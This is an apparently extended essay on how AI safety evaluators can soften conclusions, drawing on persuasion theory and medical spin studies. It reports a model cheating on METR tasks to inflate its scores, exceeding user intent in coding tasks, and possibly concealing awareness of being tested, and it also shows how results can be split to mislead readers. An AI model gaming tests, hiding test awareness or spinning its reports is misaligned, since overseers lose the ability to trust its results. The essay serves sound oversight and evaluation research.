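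A reading assigns a probability to the data in each possible state of the world. The audience compares the readings on offer and adopts the one that makes the data most likely, given what it believed beforehand. Let h be the data, ω the state of the world and μ₀ the audience's prior beliefs about ω. The audience prefers reading m to reading m′ if

Pr(h | m, μ₀) = ∫ πₘ(h | ω) dμ₀(ω) ≥ ∫ πₘ′(h | ω) dμ₀(ω) = Pr(h | m′, μ₀)

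Here πₘ(h | ω) is the probability of the data in state ω according to reading m.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and starts out considering every success rate equally likely. If a single unknown rate governs every startup, a particular sequence of s successes and f failures has the probability

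s! f! / (s + f + 1)!

and the investor should expect the next startup to succeed with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). For three successes and two failures, the sequence has a probability of 1.7%, and the investor expects success with a probability of 57%.

A persuader then tells the investor that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. Under this reading, the sequence has a probability of 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3%, and the chance of success next time rises to 80%. The investor adopts this reading because it fits the record about five times better, although in the example the plain reading is true.

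An evaluator can do the same with the cyber suite. Suppose it searches the log and finds a way to divide the tasks into a group of 30, of which the model solved 22, and a group of 20, of which it solved 9. It describes the 20 as "the most realistic tasks" and argues that only these bear on real attacks. The probabilities of the full sequence under the two readings are:

Plain reading: 31! 19! / 51! ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶

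Divided reading: (22! 8! / 31!) × (9! 11! / 21!) ≈ 15.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of 50 outcomes is unlikely, but only their ratio matters. The divided reading fits 2.4 times better, so readers adopt it. Their estimate of the model's success rate in real attacks then drops from 62% to 45%, which is below the danger threshold, even though the evaluator hasn't changed any log entries.

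The better fit may be due to chance. If the model is equally likely to solve each of the 50 tasks, a group of 20 chosen without looking at the outcomes will contain nine or fewer of the 31 solved tasks about 4% of the time. An evaluator who tries ten unrelated ways of choosing the "realistic" 20 has about a 35% chance of finding at least one such group. Readers would see only that group, not the other nine. A check for missing runs wouldn't reveal this, because the report includes every run.

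An even simpler reading is that any recent model would solve about 62% of these tasks, whether or not it is dangerous. A score of 31 is unsurprising under this reading, which fits the score about six times better than the plain reading does. But it gives readers no reason to change their minds about whether the model is dangerous.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the better an interpretation fits the data, the less it can move people from their prior beliefs. In their example, nobody can convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw marks the next LeBron James, because free throws are common and such players are extremely rare. Someone who wants to change minds therefore has to accept a worse fit. But an evaluator who softens a conclusion often only needs to keep readers from becoming more worried, and a close fit helps with that.

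Either interpretation might be right, since some cyber tasks are unrealistic and some tests fail to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. But if the evaluator chose the interpretation after seeing the score, readers can't tell whether it is sound or just convenient.

Publishing more data doesn't necessarily make a conclusion fairer. A longer record gives a persuader more places to split the data, although Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a large body of data with only one plausible interpretation does limit the persuader. An evaluator who releases the logs of all eight suites gives critics more evidence, but also has more ways to explain away the fifth suite's result. Competition may not help either, because in the theory rival persuaders push each other towards interpretations that fit the data so closely that nobody learns much from it.

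The theory assumes a fairly passive audience. People judge the readings that others supply but don't come up with their own, and they don't discount a reading because the persuader chose it after seeing the data. An experienced security researcher reading a cyber report would come up with other readings and would discount one chosen that way. Schwartzstein and Sunderam say their main results still hold, at least qualitatively, when the audience is more sceptical of biased persuaders or averages over several readings.

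In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory in a preregistered experiment. They showed investors and advisers the same ten-year record of a fictional company's successes and failures. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and investors had to estimate the chance of success under the current one. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, others if it was low, and others if it was accurate. Each adviser sent a story consisting of the year of the change and the success rates before and after it.

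Investors moved towards their advisers' claims even when they knew the adviser had no private information. They moved further when the story fitted the record better, and Barron and Fries confirmed that fit was the cause by varying it themselves. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true process, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. Telling investors about the adviser's incentives did not bring the average investor closer to the truth, which suggests that a conflict-of-interest statement may not protect readers of evaluator reports. However, the investors were judging a fictional company from ten data points, without the expertise or time that a regulator could bring.

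Requiring evaluators to interpret results in advance may not be enough to ensure a fair conclusion. Aina's *Tailored Stories* examines a persuader who must supply interpretations before knowing the data, but may supply several. Once the data arrive, the audience adopts whichever interpretation fits best. An evaluator who announced in advance that a high score could mean danger, an easy test or a leaked answer key would still have left its conclusion open.

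### Spin in registered trials

Medicine offers a way to test the argument, because researchers have registered trials for two decades and others have compared the trials' conclusions with their results. Researchers call it spin when a report makes results look more favourable than they are. If recording the planned tests were enough to keep conclusions fair, spin should be rare in registered trials.

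*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) covers 322 acupuncture trials from 2013 to 2017. In 78 of them, at least one specified primary outcome showed no statistically significant benefit. In 44 of those 78 (56.4%), the abstract's conclusion still called the treatment effective or beneficial. More than half of the 44 claimed a benefit without taking the failed primary outcome into account.

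| Registration | Trials without a significant primary outcome | Trials with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial or within a month of its start | 27 | 13 (48%) |
| Later | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Never | 26 | 17 (65%) |

Spin was somewhat less common in registered trials, at 27 of 52 compared with 17 of 26, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.335). Registration may still have an effect, because with so few trials, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 36 percentage points less spin in registered trials to 9 points more. Treating a nonsignificant difference as proof of equivalence is one of the kinds of spin that Won and colleagues looked for. The first row of the table is better evidence for the argument here, because nearly half of the trials that registered on time still had spin in the abstract.

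Registration may also change the form that spin takes. In seven of the 27 registered trials with spin, researchers acknowledged that the primary outcome had failed and then emphasised something more favourable, but this happened in none of the 17 unregistered trials with spin. When the primary outcome is on public record, researchers may be less likely to ignore it and more likely to draw attention away from it, though seven trials are too few to be sure. Registration also didn't reliably stop researchers from changing their outcomes. Of the 64 trials that were registered on time and named a primary outcome in print, 25 had changed it in some way.

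*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) looked at 71 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two reviewers independently checked each trial for several kinds of spin and found spin in 25 of the trials, some of which had more than one kind.

| Kind of spin | Trials |
|---|---|
| Optimistic language | 20 |
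| Emphasis on secondary outcomes | 12 |
| Emphasis on a subgroup of patients | 6 |
| Unsupported claims that treatments are equivalent | 5 |
| Blaming the trial's design for a null result | 5 |
| Leaving out an outcome | 3 |
| Switching the analysis | 0 |

A register and a set of commitments could expose the omissions and any switched analyses, which make up the bottom two rows. They would do little about the 20 trials with optimistic language, such as calling weak results "encouraging" or describing a "trend toward improvement". The results section covered the primary outcome in 69 of the 71 trials, so a reader who got that far could usually find it.

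Reporting was better overall in the myeloma trials than in the acupuncture trials. The reviewers judged that 63 of the 71 conclusions matched the primary result. Spin was more common when the primary outcome had failed, affecting 14 of 22 such trials, compared with 9 of the 46 in which it had succeeded. Similarly, an AI evaluator with an awkward score has a reason to choose words carefully that an evaluator with a reassuring score doesn't have.

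### Separating omission from spin

Researchers can use drug regulators' records to measure omission and spin in the same set of trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to preregister every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, so its reviews include results from trials that never reached a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (De Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) used these reviews to track whether and how 105 antidepressant trials were published.

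The FDA considered 53 of the trials positive, and companies published all but one of them. It considered the other 52 negative or questionable. Most of these either were never published or were published in altered form.

| What happened to the 52 trials | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody published the trial | 27 |
| The authors dropped or switched outcomes, which made the trial look positive | 10 |
| The authors reported the primary result, but the abstract called the drug effective | 5 |
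| The authors reported the primary result, with milder spin in the abstract | 5 |
| The article had no abstract, and its discussion claimed a "trend for efficacy" | 1 |
| The authors said plainly that the drug did no better than placebo | 4 |

Omission was the larger problem. It accounts for the first two rows, or 37 of the 52 trials, and an enforced register could have exposed all of them. But of the remaining 15 trials, where readers could see the true primary result, 11 had some form of spin. In one of them, from 1986, the drug fluoxetine (Prozac) missed statistical significance with a p-value of 0.10. The published conclusion was still that its antidepressant effect was "significantly more marked" than that of placebo. Fifteen trials is a small number, and nobody knows how honest reports of the other 37 would have been worded.

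The record has improved since journals began requiring trial registration in 2005 and US law in 2007. Companies published all 25 trials in the sample that ended in 2004 or later, including nine negative ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared four newer antidepressants with twelve older ones. Journal articles agreed with the FDA's verdict in 11% of negative trials for the older drugs and 47% (7 of 15) for the newer ones. De Vries worked on both studies, and their data overlap, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

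Registration is probably part of the reason companies now publish more of their trials and report the right outcome more often, although other rules and attitudes changed over the same years. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, another analysis of antidepressant trials, raises the possibility that subtler biases such as spin will matter more as fewer trials go unpublished. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, an AI evaluator who can no longer leave out the cyber suite's results will put more effort into wording the sentence that describes them.

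### Financial ties and favourable conclusions

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to favour mild interpretations of its results. The closest parallel in medicine is research by people with financial ties to a drug's manufacturer.

Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, examined 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure. A meta-analysis combines the data from several earlier studies. The researchers rated each meta-analysis's results and conclusions separately, counting the results as favourable if the statistics supported the drug and the conclusions as favourable if the authors supported it. Forty-nine of the meta-analyses had financial ties to a single drug company.

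The 49 meta-analyses with ties to one drug company were no more likely than the others to have favourable results. Of these 49, 27 (55%) had favourable results but 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions, so at least 18 reached a favourable conclusion without favourable results. After adjusting for the quality of the meta-analyses, Yank and colleagues found that the odds of a favourable conclusion were about five times as high for those with ties to one company. The 95% interval was wide, from 1.5 to 17. Results and conclusions agreed very well in meta-analyses funded by non-profit organisations.

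The journals' editors and reviewers presumably read both the full results and the conclusions before publication, but they let the mismatch through.

The study's obvious weakness is that one researcher, who knew which papers had company ties, rated almost everything. A critic raised this in a letter to the BMJ, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011). The critic also checked a few of the papers that seemed to have favourable conclusions without favourable results, and found a doubtful rating on the second one. Its authors had ties to the maker of losartan, but they had concluded only that losartan and three competing drugs were comparably effective. The critic's own company writes manuscripts for drug companies, but that doesn't make the example wrong.

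Yank and colleagues had anticipated some of this and had a second researcher, who didn't know about the financial ties, rate a random sample of 24 papers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two raters scored 0.74 for results and 0.60 for conclusions. Agreement on the conclusions was therefore only moderate, and they are the half of the comparison that matters most. In the accompanying editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, Epstein (2007) acknowledged the subjectivity and the unblinded ratings but thought the main findings were likely to hold up. The arithmetic partly supports him. If nine of the 18 mismatches were rating errors, 73% of the conclusions would still have been favourable, compared with 55% of the results. But an unblinded rater could have made more errors than that, or errors that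 all went the same way.

A broader review supports the finding but makes it less striking. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled evidence from 75 papers on drug and device research. In the six papers that compared results with conclusions, agreement between the two was about 17% less common in industry-sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.98). But industry-sponsored studies were also 27% more likely to have favourable results. In the wider literature, sponsorship is therefore associated with both better results and more favourable interpretations, and the clear split between results and conclusions that Yank and colleagues found may be particular to blood pressure drugs. Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, so it isn't entirely independent.

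Spin has sources other than money. Researchers who have worked on a treatment for years may want it to succeed whoever pays them. In the myeloma trials, spin was more common with non-profit funding (8 of 12 trials) than with industry or mixed funding (14 of 54). The non-profit trials had also missed their primary outcomes more often, and after Singstock and colleagues adjusted for that and other features of the trials, the difference in spin was no longer significant.

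### How far the medical evidence carries over to AI

All of these studies are observational. Nobody assigned researchers at random to register a trial or to take a company's money, so those who did may differ in other ways. Won and colleagues found, for example, that registered trials were more likely to have a sound method of randomising patients. Careful researchers may both register their trials and write restrained conclusions, in which case registration itself could have even less effect than the table suggests.

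Spin in drug trials also differs in direction, since it mostly exaggerates a benefit, whereas an AI evaluator who softens a conclusion plays down a danger. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) is a closer comparison. The researchers examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. They classed a conclusion that the evidence was inconclusive as favourable to the drinks, because it is consistent with the drinks doing no harm. The fictional evaluator's "no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability" would count as favourable on the same grounds.

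In 15 of the reviews, the results were clearly unfavourable to the drinks. Seven of these had an author with financial ties to the food industry, and five of the seven still reached a favourable conclusion. The other two reached an unfavourable conclusion and had funding from industries that compete with sweetener makers. None of the eight reviews without known ties reached a favourable conclusion. The pattern is strong for such a small sample, but Mandrioli and colleagues couldn't agree on how to classify the results of another 12 reviews. Some of the reviews that called the evidence inconclusive may also have been right.

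Most drug trials have a primary outcome and a conventional cut-off for statistical significance, so a rater can determine fairly mechanically whether a trial failed and then check whether the abstract reports the failure. Readers of AI reports usually lack these standards. A report may cover eight suites without identifying the most important one, and its conclusion may rest on safeguards that no score measures. Two raters who moderately agree about blood pressure drug trials might agree much less about whether "no conclusive evidence" fairly describes a result of 31 out of 50.

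Evaluators' incentives also differ from those of medical researchers, who often need a positive result to get into a good journal. An AI evaluator can publish either kind of result, but may need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Some evaluators depend on donations from people who worry about AI, which could tempt them to overstate a danger. Commitments would do just as little to prevent that, because the evaluator could publish the same 31 out of 50, call it proof that the model can carry out real attacks, and still pass every check on its logs.

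## How softening shows in a report

Once an evaluator has published complete results, a reader can look for softening by comparing them with the conclusion. It helps to read the results first, because a ready-made interpretation can sway readers, as it did the investors in Barron and Fries's experiment. Someone who starts with "no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability" will probably read the cyber score with that conclusion in mind.

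### Reading from the results upwards

A reader can take the parts of a report in this order:

1. Find the most worrying result. In the fictional case this is the cyber score, 31 out of 50, which may be in an appendix.
2. Find the threshold for that result. Without one, the evaluator can call almost any score acceptable.
3. Find out who set the threshold, and when. A threshold from a registered plan is worth more than one that first appears next to the score.
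4. Find the sentence that interprets the result. A reader who has already drafted a version from the score and the threshold alone has something to compare it with.
5. Read the summary, and compare it with that sentence.

Each part should follow from the ones before it. If it doesn't, the mismatch usually takes one of five forms.

| Form | Sign in the cyber report | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
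| Moved threshold | The test plan has a threshold of 50%, and the report uses 70% | The evaluator learned that the tasks were easier than real attacks |
| Changed baseline | The report compares 62% with the previous model's 58%, not with the threshold | Readers want to know what is new about this model |
| Mild choice of headline number | The headline gives the average of all eight suites | An average depends less on one odd suite |
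| Hedging that grows towards the summary | "Above the threshold" becomes "some signs of possible capability" | The evaluator is being careful with readers who won't see the details |
| Reversed burden of proof | "No evidence of danger" replaces "cannot rule out danger" | Scientists normally assume there is no effect until the data show one |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so finding one is only a reason to look more closely. A report may contain more than one sign, as in 11 of the myeloma trials that Singstock and colleagues reviewed.

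### Moved thresholds

Developers write many of the thresholds that evaluators use, in policies that state which safeguards each capability requires. They revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in under five months. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026), so a reader can check which wording applied on the day of a test.

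On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, the protection against theft that it requires for models above a certain level of danger. Under the old standard, Anthropic had to be able to stop insiders from stealing a model unless they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Under the new one, it no longer had to be able to stop insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

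Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that theft plays little part in the risk of amateurs using a model to make weapons. It had also applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure the model needed it. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met the old standard the day before the change. If it did, the revision made little difference to the release, but otherwise Anthropic relaxed a requirement it would have failed to meet.

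A developer may say that a revision only clarifies what it always meant. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording was about helping moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. The policy-tracking service ConductAtlas quotes the new wording in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under that wording, the model must be able to replace expertise that a team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its past arguments that a model was below the old threshold also show that the model is below the new one.

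That would be true even if Anthropic had raised the threshold, because a model below a lower threshold is also below a higher one. Readers need to know whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. Anthropic could settle this by assessing its next few models against both wordings.

In April 2026, Anthropic also specified that AI "doubling the rate of progress" meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Readers had pointed out the ambiguity, and Anthropic says the substance hasn't changed much. The clarified threshold is probably harder to reach, because researchers could become twice as productive without the rate of progress doubling. The difference matters now that METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, although METR's baseline may not be the 2018–2024 rate in Anthropic's policy.

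OpenAI has changed its rules too. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Its previous limit was "medium risk". Better safeguards could justify that change, but OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's model less dangerous.

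In August 2026, the order of events was more helpful to readers, because OpenAI published its verdict on a model before saying that it was rewriting the framework it had used. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. "Critical" is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its thresholds. Eleven days later, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

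### Changed baselines

An evaluator can leave the threshold unchanged but compare the score with something else, such as the previous model's score. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a developer's last six models solved 40%, 45%, 49%, 53%, 58% and 62% of the cyber tasks. The evaluator could truthfully write "similar to the previous model" in each report, and readers might never learn that the fourth model had crossed the threshold.

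New tests also make comparisons harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company replaced an older set of hacking challenges with 63 harder ones that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved. It did so because its models now solved most of the old set. It also dropped two tests of AI research ability, one because it was nearly saturated and the other because some questions were impossible under test conditions. These are good reasons, but a harder test gives lower scores, so a reader who compares this year's percentages with last year's could wrongly conclude that capability had declined. OpenAI reduced this problem by running earlier models on several of the new tests.

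A report can also switch between relative and absolute comparisons. At the start of the card, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended on coding tasks, "though absolute rates remain low". According to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. OpenAI gave readers both comparisons, but a reader who remembers only "low" might be surprised by the one-in-400 figure.

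### Three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, shows how much the choice of headline number can matter. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It raised its score in ways the tasks didn't allow, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

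| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheated attempt as a success seems too generous because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's largest estimate is more than 20 times its smallest, whereas in the fictional case a similar choice about three looked-up answers moved the cyber score only from 60% to 56%.

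Readers know that METR had a choice of estimates because it printed all three and said that it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It could have printed only the 11.3 hours. That was the result of its standard method, so the report would still have passed a check against a registered plan. According to Transformer, the figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked unremarkable.

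This left METR without a reliable number of its own. METR concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR therefore didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

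A reader who works upwards through the report will start with the estimate of over 270 hours. The threshold comes from version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which dates from April 2025, so nobody changed it to suit this result. But METR doesn't say how many hours would meet the threshold, so none of the three estimates can be compared with it. The conclusion depends little on the test itself and mostly on a comparison with other models and on scores from the company whose model was tested. It may well be right, and METR presents it as a belief, not a measurement.

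METR also described the visible cheating as reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared it, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. Transformer was sceptical, because another evaluator, Apollo Research, had found that the model was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested, and a model hiding its awareness of tests would also mention it less. Presenting a bad result as good news can be a form of softening, but METR did say what would change its mind. It might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

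OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR states that their review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

A mild headline can also be the best supported one. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools, although they had expected to work faster. METR considered the headline "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which had stronger evidence because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. It chose "AI Slows Down Developers", with qualifications, because it had measured a real slowdown. Either headline would have been honest, and a reader who saw only the milder one would have had no reason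 to suspect softening.

### Hedging that grows towards the summary

A reader can check whether a summary's author treated qualifications the same way for worrying and reassuring findings. If the author changed "above the threshold" to "possibly above the threshold" and "the safeguards are probably adequate" to "the safeguards are adequate", both changes make the report milder.

A summary can overstate a study's results, so it is worth comparing with the full text. In *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for psychiatric trials whose abstracts claimed that a treatment worked. About a third of the abstracts overstated the results in the full text.

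OpenAI's system card briefly summarizes METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI labels the summary as its own and links to the original. The summary includes the high rate of cheating and METR's view that the result wasn't robust, but none of the three estimates. OpenAI also adds its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. The estimates were unreliable, which is a fair reason to leave them out of one paragraph, but readers can't tell from the card that one scoring method gave more than 270 hours.

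The summary also changes the basis for METR's conclusion. METR judged the model's capabilities from benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and discussed OpenAI's reports of incidents separately, in a passage about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's version has METR considering "other evaluation results and incident-reporting" and leaves out the trend. The difference is small and may be an accident of shortening the text, but readers can find it only by comparing the two documents.

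Qualifications can also disappear from reassuring statements. In the body of the card, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't produce working exploits of critical severity in the software it tested "in standard configurations". The opening summary doesn't mention configurations. It says the models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", though they did find "vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits". Later in the card, OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company, gave the model 197 challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. The model solved 19, and its findings included serious flaws in widely used systems. If those systems don't count as hardened, which is possible, the summary is accurate, but it is still milder than the strongest result in the body.

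### "No evidence of" and "cannot rule out"

By reporting "no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability", the fictional evaluator treats the model as safe until proven otherwise. Similarly, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* lists using a nonsignificant result to rule out an adverse event as one of the standard kinds of spin.

The smaller the test, the easier it is to find no conclusive evidence. Suppose the evaluator calls a score conclusive if a model exactly at the 50% threshold would reach it by luck less than 5% of the time. With 50 tasks, a model has to solve at least 32. A model with a true success rate of 62% will fall short about 55% of the time. With ten tasks, a model has to solve at least nine, and the same 62% model will fall short about 94% of the time.

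"Cannot rule out" has the opposite weakness. With ten tasks and the same standard of proof, the evaluator can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model solves at most one. If the model's true rate were 40%, which is below the threshold, the test would still fail to rule out the capability about 95% of the time. An evaluator who uses either phrase should therefore say how likely the test was to detect a danger if there was one.

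Developers sometimes accept the more demanding conclusion when they are uncertain about a model's capabilities. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities in Astra, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed it.

For tests of deception, "no evidence" is even weaker, because a deceptive model would try to leave none. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo Research did not find evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it tested. This wording reverses the burden of proof and describes the risk relative to other models. In 16% of samples, the model mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that this could mean either that the model was less aware of the tests or that its awareness was harder to see.

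The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, looked for signs that the model would sabotage safety research. OpenAI reports that the institute's results provide "initial evidence against" a strong tendency towards explicit, targeted sabotage, with the caveat that the institute tested few scenarios and the model sometimes knew it was being tested. This wording is more informative than "no evidence of sabotage" because it specifies which claim the data support and how strongly.

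### When developers don't explain what a result means

Most published criticism of mild conclusions concerns developers' reports on their own models. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that the models' results often looked strong, and that the companies usually failed to explain why those results showed that the models weren't too dangerous.

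OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model came close to the maximum score on the first and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but it didn't say what result would have shown that they already could. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic repeatedly said that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but that comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

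One of Stein-Perlman's examples shows why a reader should also look up the previous report. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said scores on a set of biology questions were so high that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said the new models were below the test's threshold and didn't mention its earlier view.

He also argued that developers often failed to get the best performance out of their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Both scores are valid, but allowing several attempts is closer to how people use a model in practice.

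Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples of weak testing selectively, and that some of the companies' choices may have been better than the published summaries suggest. He also accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety. His post includes no replies from the companies. But his main complaint would hold even if the models were safe, because readers can't check a company's conclusion unless the company says what score would have worried it.

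OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 partly answers him. In one biology test, OpenAI compared DNA sequences designed by the model with those from a widely available program. It set an indicative threshold of a 90% win rate and explained that this figure came from a survey of 20 independent experts and from its own specialists. For cyber capabilities, OpenAI quotes its definition of Critical and explains that the model fell short because it found promising flaws in well-protected software but never turned one into a complete working exploit without help. A reader can dispute this argument, which wasn't possible with the phrase "on the cusp".

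The section on AI self-improvement is less clear. OpenAI says none of the models reached the High threshold and describes what they still did badly, such as debugging the hardest research problems. But the section doesn't include the score that would have counted as High on any of the five tests.

Some thresholds may be hard to express as scores. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. Readers learned how uncertain the judgement was but had no numerical threshold to compare the result with.

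None of these examples shows an outside evaluator softening a conclusion. The closest is METR's admission about the unflattering claims it left out of its Frontier Risk Report. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because softening by an evaluator would be harder to detect than softening by a developer, even if it were common. Critics can compare a developer's successive reports on its models, but an evaluator's earlier drafts and estimates normally stay private.

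### Do accurate numbers protect readers?

Medical researchers have run randomised trials to find out whether readers rely on the results or on the wording of the conclusion.

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on the main outcome but whose conclusions had spin. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read one version and rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average rating was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small. The clinicians also rated the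 trials with spin as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem and still been influenced.

Three years later, Shinohara and colleagues ran a similar trial with primary care doctors in Japan and found almost no effect. The ratings of benefit differed by 0.07 points, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42. But the doctors rated the overstated conclusions about one point less valid than the accurate ones.

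In Boutron's trial, the spin could include leaving out the main outcome or reporting it incompletely, so some readers may not have had the numbers they needed. The Japanese researchers added the main results wherever an abstract lacked them and changed only the conclusion. Their trial is therefore the better test of softening on its own, and it suggests that accurate numbers right next to the conclusion protect readers from being misled. But the trials also used different doctors and abstracts, so the added numbers may not fully explain the different results.

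Many doctors also accepted the overstatement, which the average does not show. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalysed the Japanese data. Of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 127 (44%) gave it a validity score of 5 or more out of 10. Doctors who had led clinical research were more likely to score it below 5 (67%, compared with 49% of the rest), but they were also more likely to mark down accurate conclusions, so some of their advantage may have been general suspicion. Attending a workshop on evidence-based medicine made no clear difference. Only 11% of invited doctors responded, and they may have been unusually interested in research.

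People without medical training seem easier to influence than clinicians. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, showed patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies, with or without spin. Spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points in the three trials, at least twice the effect on clinicians in the 2014 trial. An official or journalist who reads about an AI evaluation in the news is probably in a similar position, without the logs or the training to interpret them.

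Little other research addresses the question. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports on spin, and only two of them examined its effect on readers. Nobody in these trials read an AI report, and the spin exaggerated a benefit instead of playing down a danger.

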